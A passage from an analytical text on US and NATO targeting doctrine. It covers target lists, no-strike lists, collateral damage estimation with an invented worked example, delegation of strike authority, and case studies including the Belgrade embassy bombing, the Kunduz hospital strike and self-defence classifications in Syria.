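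The decision stays with the commander partly because it is only partly a legal question. A lawyer can explain what counts as a military advantage, but whether two nights without the enemy's radar control would change the campaign is a military judgement. Keeping advice separate from command also prevents a commander from passing responsibility to the lawyer. The risk is that a commander may press ahead against cautious advice. NATO requires formal records of the decisions and the advice, especially during target development and the commander's final selection, so such a disagreement is at least visible afterwards.

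Lawyers rarely have a source of facts about a building other than the target folder. If the folder lists the wrong address for an arms agency, a lawyer can give sound advice about attacking the agency, but the bombs will still hit whoever is at that address.

NATO also involves a gender adviser, who examines how an operation may affect women, men, girls and boys differently. These differences can affect the estimate of harm. For example, if a strike stopped the port's water pumps, women might start walking to a well beside the bunker each morning. A later attack at that hour would endanger them, but a study of the area done before the first strike would not include them.

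The United States entered a reservation on this point. It does not endorse a requirement for a gender adviser to review targets before validation, and says its own procedure has no similar role. It will follow American doctrine, which, according to the reservation, requires intelligence, operations and legal staff to review targets against military objectives and the law of war. The practical difference may be smaller than the reservation suggests. NATO calls for gender analysis during target development, but its definition of the Target Validation Board names only operations, intelligence and legal staff as supporting the chair. The main difference is therefore in the analysis the board receives beforehand. The law on proportionality and precautions still requires American staff to consider expected harm to civilians of either sex, with or without a gender adviser.

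### From candidate to prioritised target

The bunker moves between lists as it passes each check, and its place on one list is often a poor guide to whether the force may attack it.

| List | What the bunker's place on it means |
|---|---|
| Target development nomination list (US) | The basic information exists, but analysts have more to do |
| Candidate target list | The bunker is in development and nobody has validated it |
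| Joint target list | The board has validated it |
| Restricted target list | The board has validated it, but conditions apply to any attack |
| Target nomination list | A component or other organisation wants the force to act against it in a particular period |
| Joint prioritised target list | The commander has approved it and given it a priority |
| Prioritised target list (NATO) | The commander has assigned it to a particular component |

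In the US system, a bunker becomes a candidate target when it meets the standards for intermediate target development and passes the command's quality control. After validation, the US keeps restricted targets off the joint target list, whereas NATO treats the restricted list as part of it. An American officer in a NATO headquarters who hears that the bunker is on the "joint target list" might therefore make the dangerous assumption that no restrictions apply.

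The bunker could stay on the joint target list for months without anyone proposing to attack it. When the air component wants to act, it nominates the bunker for a set period, often that of one air tasking order. In the American system, other components, national agencies, supporting commands and the commander's own staff can also nominate targets. A NATO commander approves the prioritised list and then divides it among the components, so the maritime component may receive a target that the air component nominated.

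The two doctrines also differ on which targets may be nominated. In the 2018 US edition, nominations come from the two validated lists. The 2021 NATO edition also describes nomination as following validation, but elsewhere it allows for nominated targets whose folders are not yet ready for validation, for instance because a member state lacks the surveillance aircraft to finish the work. A NATO nomination is therefore weaker evidence than a US one that the checks are complete.

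If the commander leaves the bunker off one day's prioritised list, it normally stays validated and a component can nominate it again. Removing it from the joint target list is more serious. The Joint Chiefs warn that removing one apparently isolated target can make a whole list ineffective. For example, if the enemy can direct its radars from either of two bunkers, a plan to blind the radars must include both, because striking only one would cause damage for very little benefit.

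### When a target needs revalidation

NATO defines validation as ensuring "continued compliance" with the commander's objectives and the law, so a target validated in March may no longer qualify in June, even if the target itself has not changed. The definition implies that a target should be reviewed when objectives, guidance or rules of engagement change, when the enemy uses the site differently, or when evidence undermines a source.

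Some of these changes are easy to notice. American commanders may revise their guidance during planning and between phases of an operation, so staff know when to compare existing targets with the new instructions. A change in the bunker's use is harder to detect, because staff receive no order about it and the enemy may leave the aerials in place. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution in their 2016 standards that a part listed in a reference handbook as critical may not be critical if the facility no longer performs its main function.

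Those standards do set a timetable for one part of the folder, the target graphics, such as annotated satellite images. In deliberate planning, analysts must revalidate all of them at least every five years, although an office in a city can change hands in a week. In a crisis, analysts must revalidate the relevant graphics as quickly as possible before operations begin.

A recent date on the folder can also mislead. When analysts review target material and find it current, they add the word "revalidated" and the date but leave the original production date unchanged. The new date doesn't mean that a board has reconsidered the objectives, the law or the rules of engagement. The analysts' review can also miss a change in who works in a building, because a new image may show only the same roof. The checks just before a strike, when American staff ask whether a target still matters and is still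 at its recorded location, may be the last chance to discover such a change.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's Kosovo campaign, an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with satellite-guided bombs. The attack killed three Chinese journalists and injured about 20 other people. The intended target was the headquarters of the Yugoslav Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, an arms agency about 300 metres away.

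The main public accounts come from Thomas Pickering, an under secretary of state, who explained the error to the Chinese government in June 1999, and George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, who testified to the House intelligence committee in July. The CIA had nominated the target. One of its officers had the directorate's correct street address and tried to locate the building using two commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None of them showed the directorate or the embassy's current location.

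The officer estimated the building's position by comparing its street number with known addresses on nearby streets. Soldiers use a similar method to find the approximate position of distant objects, but it is unsuitable for picking out a single building in a city. He mistakenly chose the embassy. Satellite images showed no flag or other marking that would have revealed the mistake, and later reviewers did not question how he had located the target.

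The database check should have revealed the mistake. China had moved its embassy from Old Belgrade to New Belgrade in 1996, and American diplomats had visited the new building. But nobody had entered the new address in the intelligence and military databases used to check targets, which still listed the embassy in Old Belgrade. When reviewers searched for protected buildings near the aimpoint, they therefore found no record that the embassy was there. An intelligence officer doubted that the CIA had found the right building and telephoned colleagues in Europe before the strike, but his concern did not stop the mission.

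Both accounts come from the government that made the error, and China rejected the explanation as unconvincing. If they are accurate, the first error was the building's location, which is established during what doctrine now calls basic development. Most of the later work could then be done correctly, but for the wrong building. The directorate's role in arms procurement could justify putting it on a target list, and a lawyer could reasonably approve an attack on it. Specialists could then measure the aimpoint precisely, and the bombs could hit that point.

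The 2016 American standards address part of this problem by ranking sources for coordinates and requiring certified analysts to measure aimpoints. Better measurement would not have been enough in Belgrade, because the embassy had been mistaken for the directorate and its coordinates would only have been more accurate. The reviewers needed separate evidence that the directorate occupied the building, such as a report from someone who had been inside.

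Under NATO's current arrangements, separate checks on a target can still repeat the same error. The alliance's target database derives mainly from the American one, according to the 2021 edition of NATO's targeting doctrine, and the no-strike list takes its first entries from NATO's database. If an embassy moves and nobody updates the American record, the analyst proposing a target, the reviewer at SHAPE and the officer checking the no-strike list could all use the old address.

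## No-strike lists, restricted targets and collateral damage estimates

Staff compare each target with the no-strike list before a strike. This check is meant to prevent an attack on an embassy or a hospital even if every earlier check has failed. A collateral damage estimate covers the harm a strike on a valid target might do to nearby people and buildings.

The main American text on no-strike lists and collateral damage estimates is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction for official use that has since become public. They had separate directives until the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2009) combined them. NATO refers its staff to the American edition of April 2018, and a course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cites a July 2024 edition. The 2015 text is therefore at least two editions out of date, and the casualty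 threshold it describes has since been dropped.

### How an object enters the list

An American regional command starts its no-strike list by searching the military's intelligence database, which codes every facility by function. Analysts pull out facilities such as hospitals, waterworks, dams, civilian schools, refugee camps, prisons, places of worship and embassies. The Joint Chiefs of Staff put these in Category I, the more sensitive of two groups, along with plants that could release toxic chemicals. Category II covers other civilian facilities, including homes, hotels, markets, stadiums, banks, food stores and public utilities.

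A search finds only objects already on record, so new entries come from other government agencies, allies, the host nation and anyone else who knows the area. Some arrive by telephone or fax. A good nomination gives the object's name, function and outline and, if possible, how many people use it and when. The coordinates must be as accurate as a target's. Analysts overseen by the Defense Intelligence Agency check the function code and look for errors such as duplicate entries or coordinates that mark only the centre of a city. If an object seems to be in danger, the command can list it first and verify it afterwards.

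The regional commander owns and approves the no-strike list, and should appoint one coordinator to manage it. The command must send the list to every subordinate level, by e-mail or other means for coalition units that cannot connect to the database. Whenever staff change the no-strike list, the joint target list or the restricted target list, they must compare it with the other two.

A protected building may stand inside a legitimate target. For example, a chapel on an enemy air base belongs on the no-strike list even though the base belongs on the joint target list. The two can share an identification number, so an analyst may have to tell them apart using only the function code, a suffix or the name.

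### How an object loses protection

If the enemy stores weapons in a school, the school loses its protection and becomes a lawful target. Under the First Geneva Convention, however, a hospital loses its protection only after the attacker has given a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and the enemy has ignored it.

Only the regional commander or a designated representative may change an object's status on the American no-strike list, unless a higher authority has reserved the decision. To remove an object, staff add a "hostile" function code to its database record and move it from the no-strike list to the joint or restricted target list. They must also record the time and reason for the change. In NATO, requests to remove an object go to the Strategic Targeting Board at SHAPE.

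The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow a force to attack a listed object before changing the lists if intelligence confirms that the enemy is using it for a military purpose and the strike cannot wait, or if troops are in contact with the enemy and taking fire from it. These exceptions are hard to avoid, since a platoon under fire from a school cannot wait for a list to be updated. But they also let a force attack without the regional commander's review when information can be poorest.

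The original protected entry normally stays in the database beside the hostile one. If the object shows no sign of returning to civilian use after 12 months, the command should work with analysts to delete the protected entry. The analysts are then supposed to keep the object under review in case civilian use resumes.

### When a protected object is also in military use

Under NATO's 2021 doctrine, a force may engage an object on the no-strike list only if there is enough intelligence that the enemy is using it contrary to its protected function and that function has ended. NATO gives the example of a hospital that the enemy uses as a command post. If the hospital still treats patients, it keeps its protected status, although military staff would class it as dual-use.

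The United States entered a reservation to this passage. It recognises no category between military objectives and other objects, so it holds that a dual-use object loses its protected status even though it still serves its protected function. It objects that NATO's wording would allow an enemy to shield a military objective by placing it with a protected object and keeping the protected object in operation.

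NATO gives no reasons for its rule, but there is a good case for it. The patients have done nothing to lose their protection, and a rule that the ward must have closed before a strike is easier to apply under pressure than a judgement about how many patient casualties a command post would justify. The American objection is strongest when the command post is inside the clinic, because under NATO's wording the enemy then benefits from keeping the patients there. It is weaker when the command post is next door, because NATO's passage concerns an enemy who is using the listed object itself.

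American doctrine is not entirely consistent on this point either. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define dual-use entities as valid military targets, which fits the reservation. But they also write that protected objects occupied by enemy combatants can lose protection when those objects "no longer also serve a legitimate civilian function or purpose", which is close to NATO's position.

NATO's wording bars the commander from attacking the clinic while it treats patients. The American approach lets the commander consider an attack once a warning has gone unheeded, but the commander must count the civilians inside as expected casualties and weigh them against the military advantage. The patients' protection under the American approach therefore depends much more on the collateral damage estimate and on the judgement of whoever reads it.

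### Restricted targets

Restricted targets, such as the radar above the port, are valid military targets, unlike objects on the no-strike list. The night-only condition on the radar protects people at the clinic. Other restrictions protect an intelligence source, avoid a political crisis or limit environmental damage. The restricted target list gives the prohibited effects, who requested the restriction and why, and who can approve an attack. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2018 edition of JP 3-60, the components nominate targets for both this list and the joint target list.

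The Joint Chiefs of Staff require commands to keep the restricted list separate from the no-strike list. An officer who confuses the two can miss a useful strike on a restricted target, or kill people whom the law protects by treating a no-strike target as one that can be attacked under certain conditions.

### The five levels of the collateral damage method

The American method is a series of increasingly detailed tests. Most of them use a collateral effects radius, the distance from an explosion within which the risk to civilians is unacceptable for that test. The radius allows for errors in the weapon's aim and in the target's coordinates. An analyst looks for civilian objects within this distance of the aimpoint or the target's outline. If there are none, the result is "low" and the analyst can normally stop. Otherwise the result is "high", which at the first four levels means only that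 the analyst has to go on to a later test.

**Level 1** establishes whether the force has identified a valid target and whether anything protected is nearby. The search radius at this level is large enough for almost any conventional weapon in the American inventory. For the enemy's radar-control bunker in the port example, the analyst would search this area for buildings, human shields and plants that could release toxic material. Every structure counts, however small, unless it is clearly uninhabitable, such as an animal pen. The images should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if the commander agrees and nothing suggests the area has changed. If the search finds nothing, the force can use almost any conventional weapon. If it finds a boarding house for dock workers near the bunker, the result is high and the analyst moves to Level 2.

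**Level 2** tests whether limiting the strike to precision-guided weapons is enough. Without yet choosing a particular bomb, the analyst uses one radius for all guided weapons with a single warhead and another for guided cluster weapons. If the boarding house is still inside the radius when the analyst measures from the bunker's outline, measuring from the exact aimpoint may exclude it. The analyst skips this level for unguided bombs and artillery.

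At **Level 3**, the analyst looks for a specific combination of weapon, warhead and fuze. A smaller bomb usually has a smaller radius. A delayed fuze lets a bomb bury itself before it explodes, so the ground absorbs the fragments and crater debris becomes the main danger. At the first three levels, the limit is a 10 percent chance of serious injury to someone standing unprotected in the open in a summer-weight uniform. If an outdoor site such as a park is still inside the radius, the strike needs a Level 5 casualty estimate. For civilian buildings, the analyst normally tries Level 4 first.

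At **Level 4**, the analyst assumes that civilians are indoors, where the greatest danger is that the blast will collapse the building. The analyst identifies how the boarding house is built, because a weak structure needs a larger radius than a strong one. Bombs must normally explode inside the target or completely underground. The limit is 1 percent, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe in one passage as the extent of structural damage and in another as its probability. They exclude cluster weapons at this level and strongly discourage unguided bombs and artillery. The analyst may recommend a direction of attack, since most fragments fly forward along the bomb's path. Planners may also move the aimpoint farther from the boarding house before going on to Level 5.

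**Level 5** estimates how many civilian casualties the strike would cause, and the rules of engagement then determine who can approve the strike. Only this level can end in a final result of "high". Some targets need a Level 5 estimate whatever the earlier tests show, including every dual-use target and any target where the enemy is holding civilians as human shields. Staff do not count civilians who shield a target voluntarily, because the Joint Chiefs treat them as taking a direct part in hostilities. If staff do not know whether the shields are volunteers, they must count them.

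Each level can reduce the expected harm to civilians, but it also adds restrictions. A small bomb with a delayed fuze that must arrive from the north may spare the boarding house, but it may also fail to destroy the bunker or force the crew to fly over an air-defence battery. Planners have to check that the weapon can still have the intended effect on the target under these restrictions.

When time is short, a forward observer, an air controller on the ground or the aircrew can make a simpler field estimate, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs call this a "degraded mode" with more risk. They want at least one certified analyst in the approval chain and do not normally authorise Level 4 analysis in the field. The qualifying course for analysts lasts five days under the 2026 syllabus.

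### An invented casualty estimate

The numbers in this example are invented. The boarding house measures 60 feet by 40 feet and has two floors, so its total floor area is 4,800 square feet. Half of that area is inside the Level 4 radius, so the strike would affect 2,400 square feet. The region's population table gives 2.5 people per 1,000 square feet at night and 0.5 during the day, when most residents are at work.

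The Joint Chiefs of Staff use this formula:

*casualty estimate = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor*

The casualty factor is either 1.0 or 0.25. For a building, it is 1.0 if any part of the building lies in the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if only the outer half reaches it. One corner of the boarding house is in the inner half, so the factor is 1.0. The rules of engagement set a threshold of 5.

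| | Night | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Affected area (square feet) | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| People per 1,000 square feet | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Casualty factor | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Expected casualties | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| Total, rounded up | 6 | 2 |
| Result with a threshold of 5 | A higher commander must decide | The commander may decide |

Because the daytime figure is within the threshold, the analyst records a low result with the restriction "Day attack only". A commander who wants to attack at night has to ask for higher approval. In the 2015 edition, that approval comes from the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they have delegated the decision.

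Small changes in the inputs can change who must approve a strike. If the same 2,400 square feet were all in the outer half of the radius, the factor would fall to 0.25 and the night estimate to 1.5, which rounds up to 2. The night strike would then no longer need higher approval, although just as many people would be asleep in the building. The population figure is also uncertain because it comes from a table of typical densities for similar buildings, unless someone has better information about this one. The Joint Chiefs warn staff never to present the result as a precise casualty count.

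### Casualty thresholds

A threshold determines who may approve a strike. Proportionality is a separate legal test, so a strike under the threshold can still be unlawful. If the enemy has abandoned the bunker, the day strike is under the threshold, but two civilian casualties would be excessive for almost no military advantage. If the bunker is instead directing missiles at a crowded city, six casualties might be proportionate, even though the commander would need permission for the strike. If a day strike would work just as well, the duty to take feasible precautions favours it, whatever the threshold.

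The last step of the method is to determine whether the harm would be excessive in relation to the expected advantage and, separately, whether the decision has to go to a higher level. Doctrine from the French armed forces' centre for joint doctrine (CICDE, 2014) likewise presents collateral damage estimation as a tool to support decisions rather than a restrictive framework.

Thresholds have varied. Late in the Kosovo campaign, the threshold for fixed targets was 20. In July 2003, Michael Gordon reported in the New York Times that air commanders in the invasion of Iraq had needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved them all. The threshold determined which strikes needed Rumsfeld's approval and was not a legal limit on civilian deaths.

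The two figures are not a good measure of how much each campaign valued civilian lives, because civilian protection also depends on how often the senior official approves strikes above the threshold and how often commanders refuse strikes below it.

The Pentagon removed the casualty cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski, a former human rights adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs who later directed Human Rights Watch's Washington office, told the publication that commanders need such a number, or something like it, to force a discussion of what harm is acceptable. Defense officials replied that their estimation process is rigorous and that they update it routinely.

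Holewinski's argument is partly persuasive, because when a number is written down before a campaign, someone senior has to choose it and others can question it. But officers may come to treat everything below a fixed number as acceptable, and it can delay a strike that is clearly lawful and urgent. Removing the number did not leave every decision with local commanders, since under the 2018 edition of JP 3-60, decisions on strikes that exceed the theatre's criteria still go to Washington.

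### What the estimate leaves out

The method does not count people whose presence the staff cannot predict, such as someone walking past the bunker or driving along the coast road. It does include predictable gatherings, so if a market opens beside the boarding house every Friday, the analyst should count the crowd or recommend another day. Omitting chance passers-by is a serious problem in a busy town, and no table could make up for it, so someone has to watch the target until the weapon lands.

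The Joint Chiefs of Staff also exclude:

- weapons that malfunction and delivery errors that nobody could foresee
- secondary explosions, for example when a bomb sets off stored ammunition
- guns and rockets that aircraft fire directly at ground targets, up to 105 mm in calibre
- tank guns and other direct-fire weapons on the ground
- nuclear weapons and cyber operations

The published radii assume rolling terrain and soft soil. On flat, open ground, the true radius can be much larger. The Joint Chiefs also acknowledge that nobody has properly measured the danger from debris thrown by a blast, although forces have seen it injure many people.

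Collateral damage estimates cover little indirect harm. Level 1 includes a check for floods, fires and toxic releases, but the casualty formula has no term for the loss of electricity or clean water. If a strike on the port's power station stopped the water pumps, the estimate would not include people who fell ill a month later. A commander judging proportionality needs to get that information from another source.

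Some of the method's other assumptions are cautious. Analysts round the radii up, and for guided bombs they assume the least accurate guidance system available for each warhead. Defense Daily quotes a proposal to recalibrate the estimates against the actual results of strikes, which could show whether this caution makes up for the omissions. The comparison would expose any underestimate of civilian harm. If the method instead overstates the harm, commanders could safely approve some strikes that they now refuse.

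Even a perfect formula for estimating collateral damage would not help if the crew attacked the wrong building. The Joint Chiefs report in a footnote that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets.

### The Kunduz hospital

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a trauma hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, northern Afghanistan. MSF counted 42 people killed, including patients and staff. The hospital was on the no-strike list, and nobody had decided that it had lost its protection.

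That November, General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, summarised the findings of the US military's investigation. US Central Command released a redacted version of the report in April 2016. The investigators found that the crew had meant to attack a compound the Taliban had seized, about 400 metres from the hospital. The gunship had taken off early, without the normal briefing or the data identifying the hospital as a no-strike location. In flight, its electronic systems failed, so headquarters could not send the crew messages or receive their video.

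The crew then believed that someone had fired a missile at them, so they moved further away. From that distance, the compound's coordinates pointed their sensors at an open field. They looked for the nearest large building that roughly matched the description they had received from the ground, and chose the hospital.

Headquarters at Bagram still had a chance to catch the error about a minute before the gunship fired, when the crew sent it the building's coordinates. The staff there had the no-strike list, but nobody noticed that the coordinates matched the hospital's. MSF telephoned some 12 minutes into the attack to report that its hospital was under fire. The gunship had stopped shooting by the time headquarters understood the mistake.

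A collateral damage estimate would probably not have prevented the attack. The edition that the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued two months later requires no formal estimate for 40 mm and 105 mm guns like those on the AC-130. An estimate for the intended compound would also have covered the area around it, but the crew were aiming at a building some 400 metres away. Comparing the final coordinates with the no-strike list would have prevented the attack, if someone had done it in the minute available.

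The investigators concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but that these violations were not war crimes because nobody had known the building was a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people. MSF called for an independent international inquiry, arguing that it could not rely on the military to investigate itself.

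## Who may order a strike and how that authority is delegated

In NATO, engagement authority, the power to approve a strike, belongs to the commanders named in the operation plan's targeting annex.

### Validation, engagement authority and weapons release

Once a board has validated a target, the commander who holds engagement authority decides whether to attack it at a particular time with a particular weapon. The commander may decide not to attack, for example because a funeral procession is passing the target.

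When a target appears suddenly, validating it and approving the engagement can be minutes apart. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2018 procedure for dynamic targeting, staff first validate the target, then resolve any restrictions, choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. Someone with the authority then approves the engagement. A task force commander who both chairs the validation board and holds engagement authority makes both decisions, which saves time but removes a chance for someone else to object.

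Clearance to release the weapon comes last. When aircraft support ground troops, a trained controller, usually called a joint terminal attack controller, checks that the aircraft is lined up on the right place and gives the pilot clearance by radio. Under the 2021 edition of NATO's doctrine, the commander of those troops may also delegate engagement authority to the controller for specific engagements, but the commander remains responsible for any weapon used. A controller who gives clearance may therefore be passing on the commander's decision or making it personally, and a recording of the radio call may not show which.

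NATO expects component commands to pass only validated and approved targets to lower-level commanders, but this approval does not relieve those commanders of their own responsibilities under the law and the rules of engagement.

### What determines the level of command

NATO's doctrine calls for control to be "delegated as low as is reasonably possible". The North Atlantic Council sets how much collateral damage it will permit in an operation. The Supreme Allied Commander passes this limit to the task force, sometimes keeping part of the authority at SHAPE, the Supreme Allied Commander's headquarters. The task force commander can approve strikes within the limit. The commander can also let the components approve strikes expected to cause less collateral damage, if the Council's and SHAPE's instructions allow it.

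A commander who has received engagement authority may delegate it only if the original grant permits delegation. Before delegating it, the commander must consider the target set, the level of risk, the weapon or other capability, and the estimated harm to civilians.

In a sample matrix in the 2021 edition of NATO's joint targeting doctrine, the level of command that may approve a strike depends on the target. A component commander may approve an attack on a military leader or a dangerous surface-to-air missile system. An attack on a loaded ballistic missile launcher requires approval from the task force commander, and an attack on a member of the enemy's political leadership requires approval from the Supreme Allied Commander.

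The matrix also ties the limit on expected harm to the level of command. The limit is Level 4 of the collateral damage method when a component commander holds the authority, and Level 5, the level at which analysts estimate civilian casualties, when a higher commander does. The matrix is less consistent about risk to friendly forces. A note suggests that the task force might hold authority for high-risk attacks and the components for medium-risk ones, yet the matrix gives the component commander authority for the high-risk attack on the missile system. A real plan would have to resolve this conflict before it was used.

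The weapon can also raise the level of approval a strike needs. A cyber operation may need approval from a higher level than a bomb aimed at the same target, and NATO may have no engagement authority over a member state's offensive cyber operations.

American doctrine is less specific about who holds the authority. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2018 edition, the joint force commander may delegate approval of the prioritised target list, and component commanders can normally change the plan on the day if they stay within the commander's guidance. For time-sensitive targets, the joint force commander may assign engagement authority by area, function or both. For example, an air component commander might hold it for missile launchers everywhere, while a land commander holds it for everything within 30 kilometres of the front.

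Delegation also has practical limits. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise that a subordinate who takes over the planning and coordination of joint targeting needs adequate communications, facilities and planning expertise. The same reasoning applies to engagement authority, because an officer who cannot see the no-strike list or reach a lawyer is poorly equipped to decide whether to strike.

### An invented authority table

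The table below is invented. It extends the port example and assumes that the Council has approved all three target sets.

| Target set | No civilian casualties expected | 1 to 5 expected | 6 or more expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence forces | Air component commander | Air component commander | Task force commander |
| Missiles | Air component commander | Task force commander | Supreme Allied Commander |
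| Electric power | Task force commander | Supreme Allied Commander | North Atlantic Council |

Nobody named in the table may delegate the authority further, and a strike with cluster weapons needs approval from one level higher.

In the first case, a drone finds a loaded missile launcher parked beside a farmhouse, and the staff expect three civilian casualties. The air component commander has the drone's video and an aircraft ten minutes away, but the decision belongs to the task force commander. Before anyone reaches the task force commander by phone, the launcher drives off along an empty road. The staff now expect no civilian casualties, so the air component commander can approve the strike. If the only aircraft within reach carries cluster weapons, the decision goes back to the task force commander.

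The second case is the power station that supplies the enemy's radar-control bunker. A strike on the turbine hall would probably kill a dozen workers, so it would need the Council's approval. Cutting the bunker's own power line in an empty field would probably kill nobody, so the task force commander could approve it. The table gives planners a reason to look for the less harmful option, because they can get it approved by the evening.

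As with a casualty threshold, approval at the right level does not make either strike lawful.

### Sensitive-target review

Some targets need higher approval because of their political or other consequences. NATO calls a target sensitive if the planned action requires review and approval at the alliance's strategic level, by a member state, or both. The Council's initiating directive for an operation may instruct the Supreme Allied Commander to identify such targets. Staff normally identify them during the first two phases of the targeting cycle and put the validated ones on the restricted target list.

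If the task force wants to strike a restricted target, it sends the request to the Joint Effects Branch at SHAPE. The Supreme Allied Commander then holds a Target Clearance Board and can approve the strike, reject it or refer it to the North Atlantic Council. Only the authority that placed the restriction can remove it, and that authority can approve the strike only if its engagement authority covers it.

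US doctrine defines a sensitive target as one where the planned action warrants review and approval by the President or the Secretary of Defense. Combatant commanders normally put the criteria in plans, orders or rules of engagement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list a high probability of collateral damage, political or diplomatic trouble, environmental harm and hostile public opinion as possible reasons for treating a target as sensitive. A strike on an isolated radar station could therefore need approval from the President or the Secretary of Defense if the station were a few hundred metres from a neutral country's border.

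Strikes whose expected harm exceeds the theatre's criteria go through a process detailed in a separate instruction, CJCSI 3122.06, *Sensitive Target Approval and Review (STAR) Process*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff state in the 2018 edition of JP 3-60 that a casualty number alone must not settle whether to authorise a strike or refer it upwards. The process was in place by 2009, when a briefing by the Joint Staff's legal office, *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, cited edition C of the instruction.

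A target can be both sensitive and time-sensitive. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a ballistic missile site where the collateral damage estimate exceeds the limit in the rules of engagement. They offer no exemption from review even if the missile may soon launch, but they call for commanders to plan for time-sensitive targets in advance. This could mean asking officials in Washington before the operation what they would allow if a launcher were found in a town.

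### How a member state can refuse

A member state can decline to carry out a strike that NATO has approved. Each contributing government can appoint a national approval authority at SHAPE or the task force headquarters, with legal, policy and targeting advisers. This official approves the use of the country's forces within limits set by the government and refers anything beyond those limits back to it. Earlier NATO doctrine called these officials "red card holders", a term the 2021 edition dropped.

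Suppose the task force commander approves the attack on the bunker's power line and assigns it to fighters from a country whose government forbids attacks on electricity supplies. That country's representative can veto the country's participation. The target stays approved, and the commander can give the mission to another ally. If no other ally has a suitable weapon within range, the strike cannot go ahead.

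Governments may also conduct their own sensitive-target reviews for targets that the Council and the Supreme Allied Commander do not consider sensitive. NATO asks them to disclose these requirements well in advance, so that planners can allow time for an answer, and to state what level of national approval is needed and how to obtain it. A government may permit less collateral damage than the Council does, but it cannot widen a NATO commander's authority by permitting more.

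The 2021 edition of NATO's joint targeting doctrine provides for a host nation to consent to all NATO targeting on its territory. It also calls for partner countries to set a maximum casualty estimate for each engagement there. A host nation's refusal applies to every country's aircraft, whereas a contributing country's veto withdraws only its own.

### The self-defence route

The procedures in NATO's targeting doctrine do not limit self-defence. Personnel may use necessary and proportionate force, including deadly force, against an attack or an imminent attack, as international law and their own country's law and policy allow. They don't need approval from the holder of engagement authority, and the target doesn't have to be validated or on a target list. They may even attack an object on the no-strike list, if they comply with the law of armed conflict.

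It is difficult to decide how far this exception extends. Member states set their own policies on self-defence, and the American standing rules of 2005 state that "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous. These rules also allow troops to defend designated foreign forces and other people, given suitable authority. An officer watching a screen far from the fighting may therefore be able to order a strike in defence of allied soldiers who have not yet seen the enemy.

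In the example of the missile launcher beside the farmhouse, who can order the strike depends on whether it is classed as self-defence. Under the invented table, the task force commander has to decide because three casualties are expected. But if the officer watching the drone video concludes that the launcher is about to fire on friendly troops, the officer may treat the strike as self-defence and order it at once, even though the same people are in the farmhouse. The officer's reading of the crew's intentions may be correct, but it replaces the commander's approval, and it lets the person who most wants to strike quickly decide which procedure applies.

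### The campaign against Islamic State

In December 2016, during the battle for Mosul, Stephen Townsend, the American general commanding the coalition against Islamic State, issued a directive that made it easier for officers near the front to call in air strikes. The Associated Press reported in February 2017 that these officers no longer had to send every request through a strike cell in Baghdad. The coalition said this made the procedure faster and denied that it had relaxed its protection of civilians. Barack Obama was still President when Townsend issued the directive, so Donald Trump's first administration was not responsible for the change.

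A strike in Mosul on 17 March 2017 tested the idea that people close to the fighting know more than distant commanders. Iraqi troops had asked for help against two snipers on a building, and an American aircraft dropped one guided bomb. US Central Command's investigation, published that May, found that at least 105 civilians died. According to the investigators, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had put in the building, though some residents disputed this. Neither the Iraqi soldiers nor the Americans knew that families were sheltering there. The investigators did not blame the delegation of strike authority in their published findings, and a distant general would not necessarily have known about the families either.

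Talon Anvil was a secret American strike cell that chose targets in Syria between 2014 and 2019, working in shifts of fewer than 20 people. Dave Philipps, Eric Schmitt and Mark Mazzetti described it in the New York Times in December 2021, relying largely on current and former military and intelligence officials. One senior official told them that the power to approve strikes had in effect moved down to the senior enlisted soldier on shift, usually a sergeant first class or master sergeant.

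The cell still had to gather intelligence and look for civilians before an offensive strike, which could take hours of drone surveillance. Former members told the reporters that from early 2017 the cell avoided much of this by classifying nearly all its strikes as self-defence, including some miles from any fighting. In a separate article that November, Philipps and Schmitt cited an Air Force officer's estimate that by late 2018 about 80 percent of the strikes called in by the wider task force were labelled self-defence.

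Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser who had seen the task force's classified casualty data, told the newspaper that the force's civilian casualty rate in Syria was ten times that of similar operations he had tracked in Afghanistan. Syria involved heavier fighting in cities, so delegation alone can't explain the difference. The accounts of the cell's methods come mostly from unnamed people, and Townsend denied that the force had been indifferent to civilians. But several of these people independently described the same way of bypassing the normal checks, and the wording of the self-defence rules makes their account plausible.

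### Changes to American strike authorities

Separate rules cover US counterterrorism strikes outside the places where the United States considers itself to be actively fighting. Presidents have repeatedly changed these rules, and most changes concern how much the White House decides itself.

Obama's policy, dated 22 May 2013, became public in August 2016. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Policy for Deadly RPA Strikes Released*, it required "near certainty" about a high-value target's identity and "near certainty" that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. The Intercept's *White House Finally Releases Its Playbook for Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* (2016) reports that the agencies' lawyers reviewed each plan before it went to senior officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA and elsewhere, and then to the President. Each plan had to give the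 legal, tactical and policy reasons for the strike, the aircraft and surveillance it would use, and how long the authority would last.

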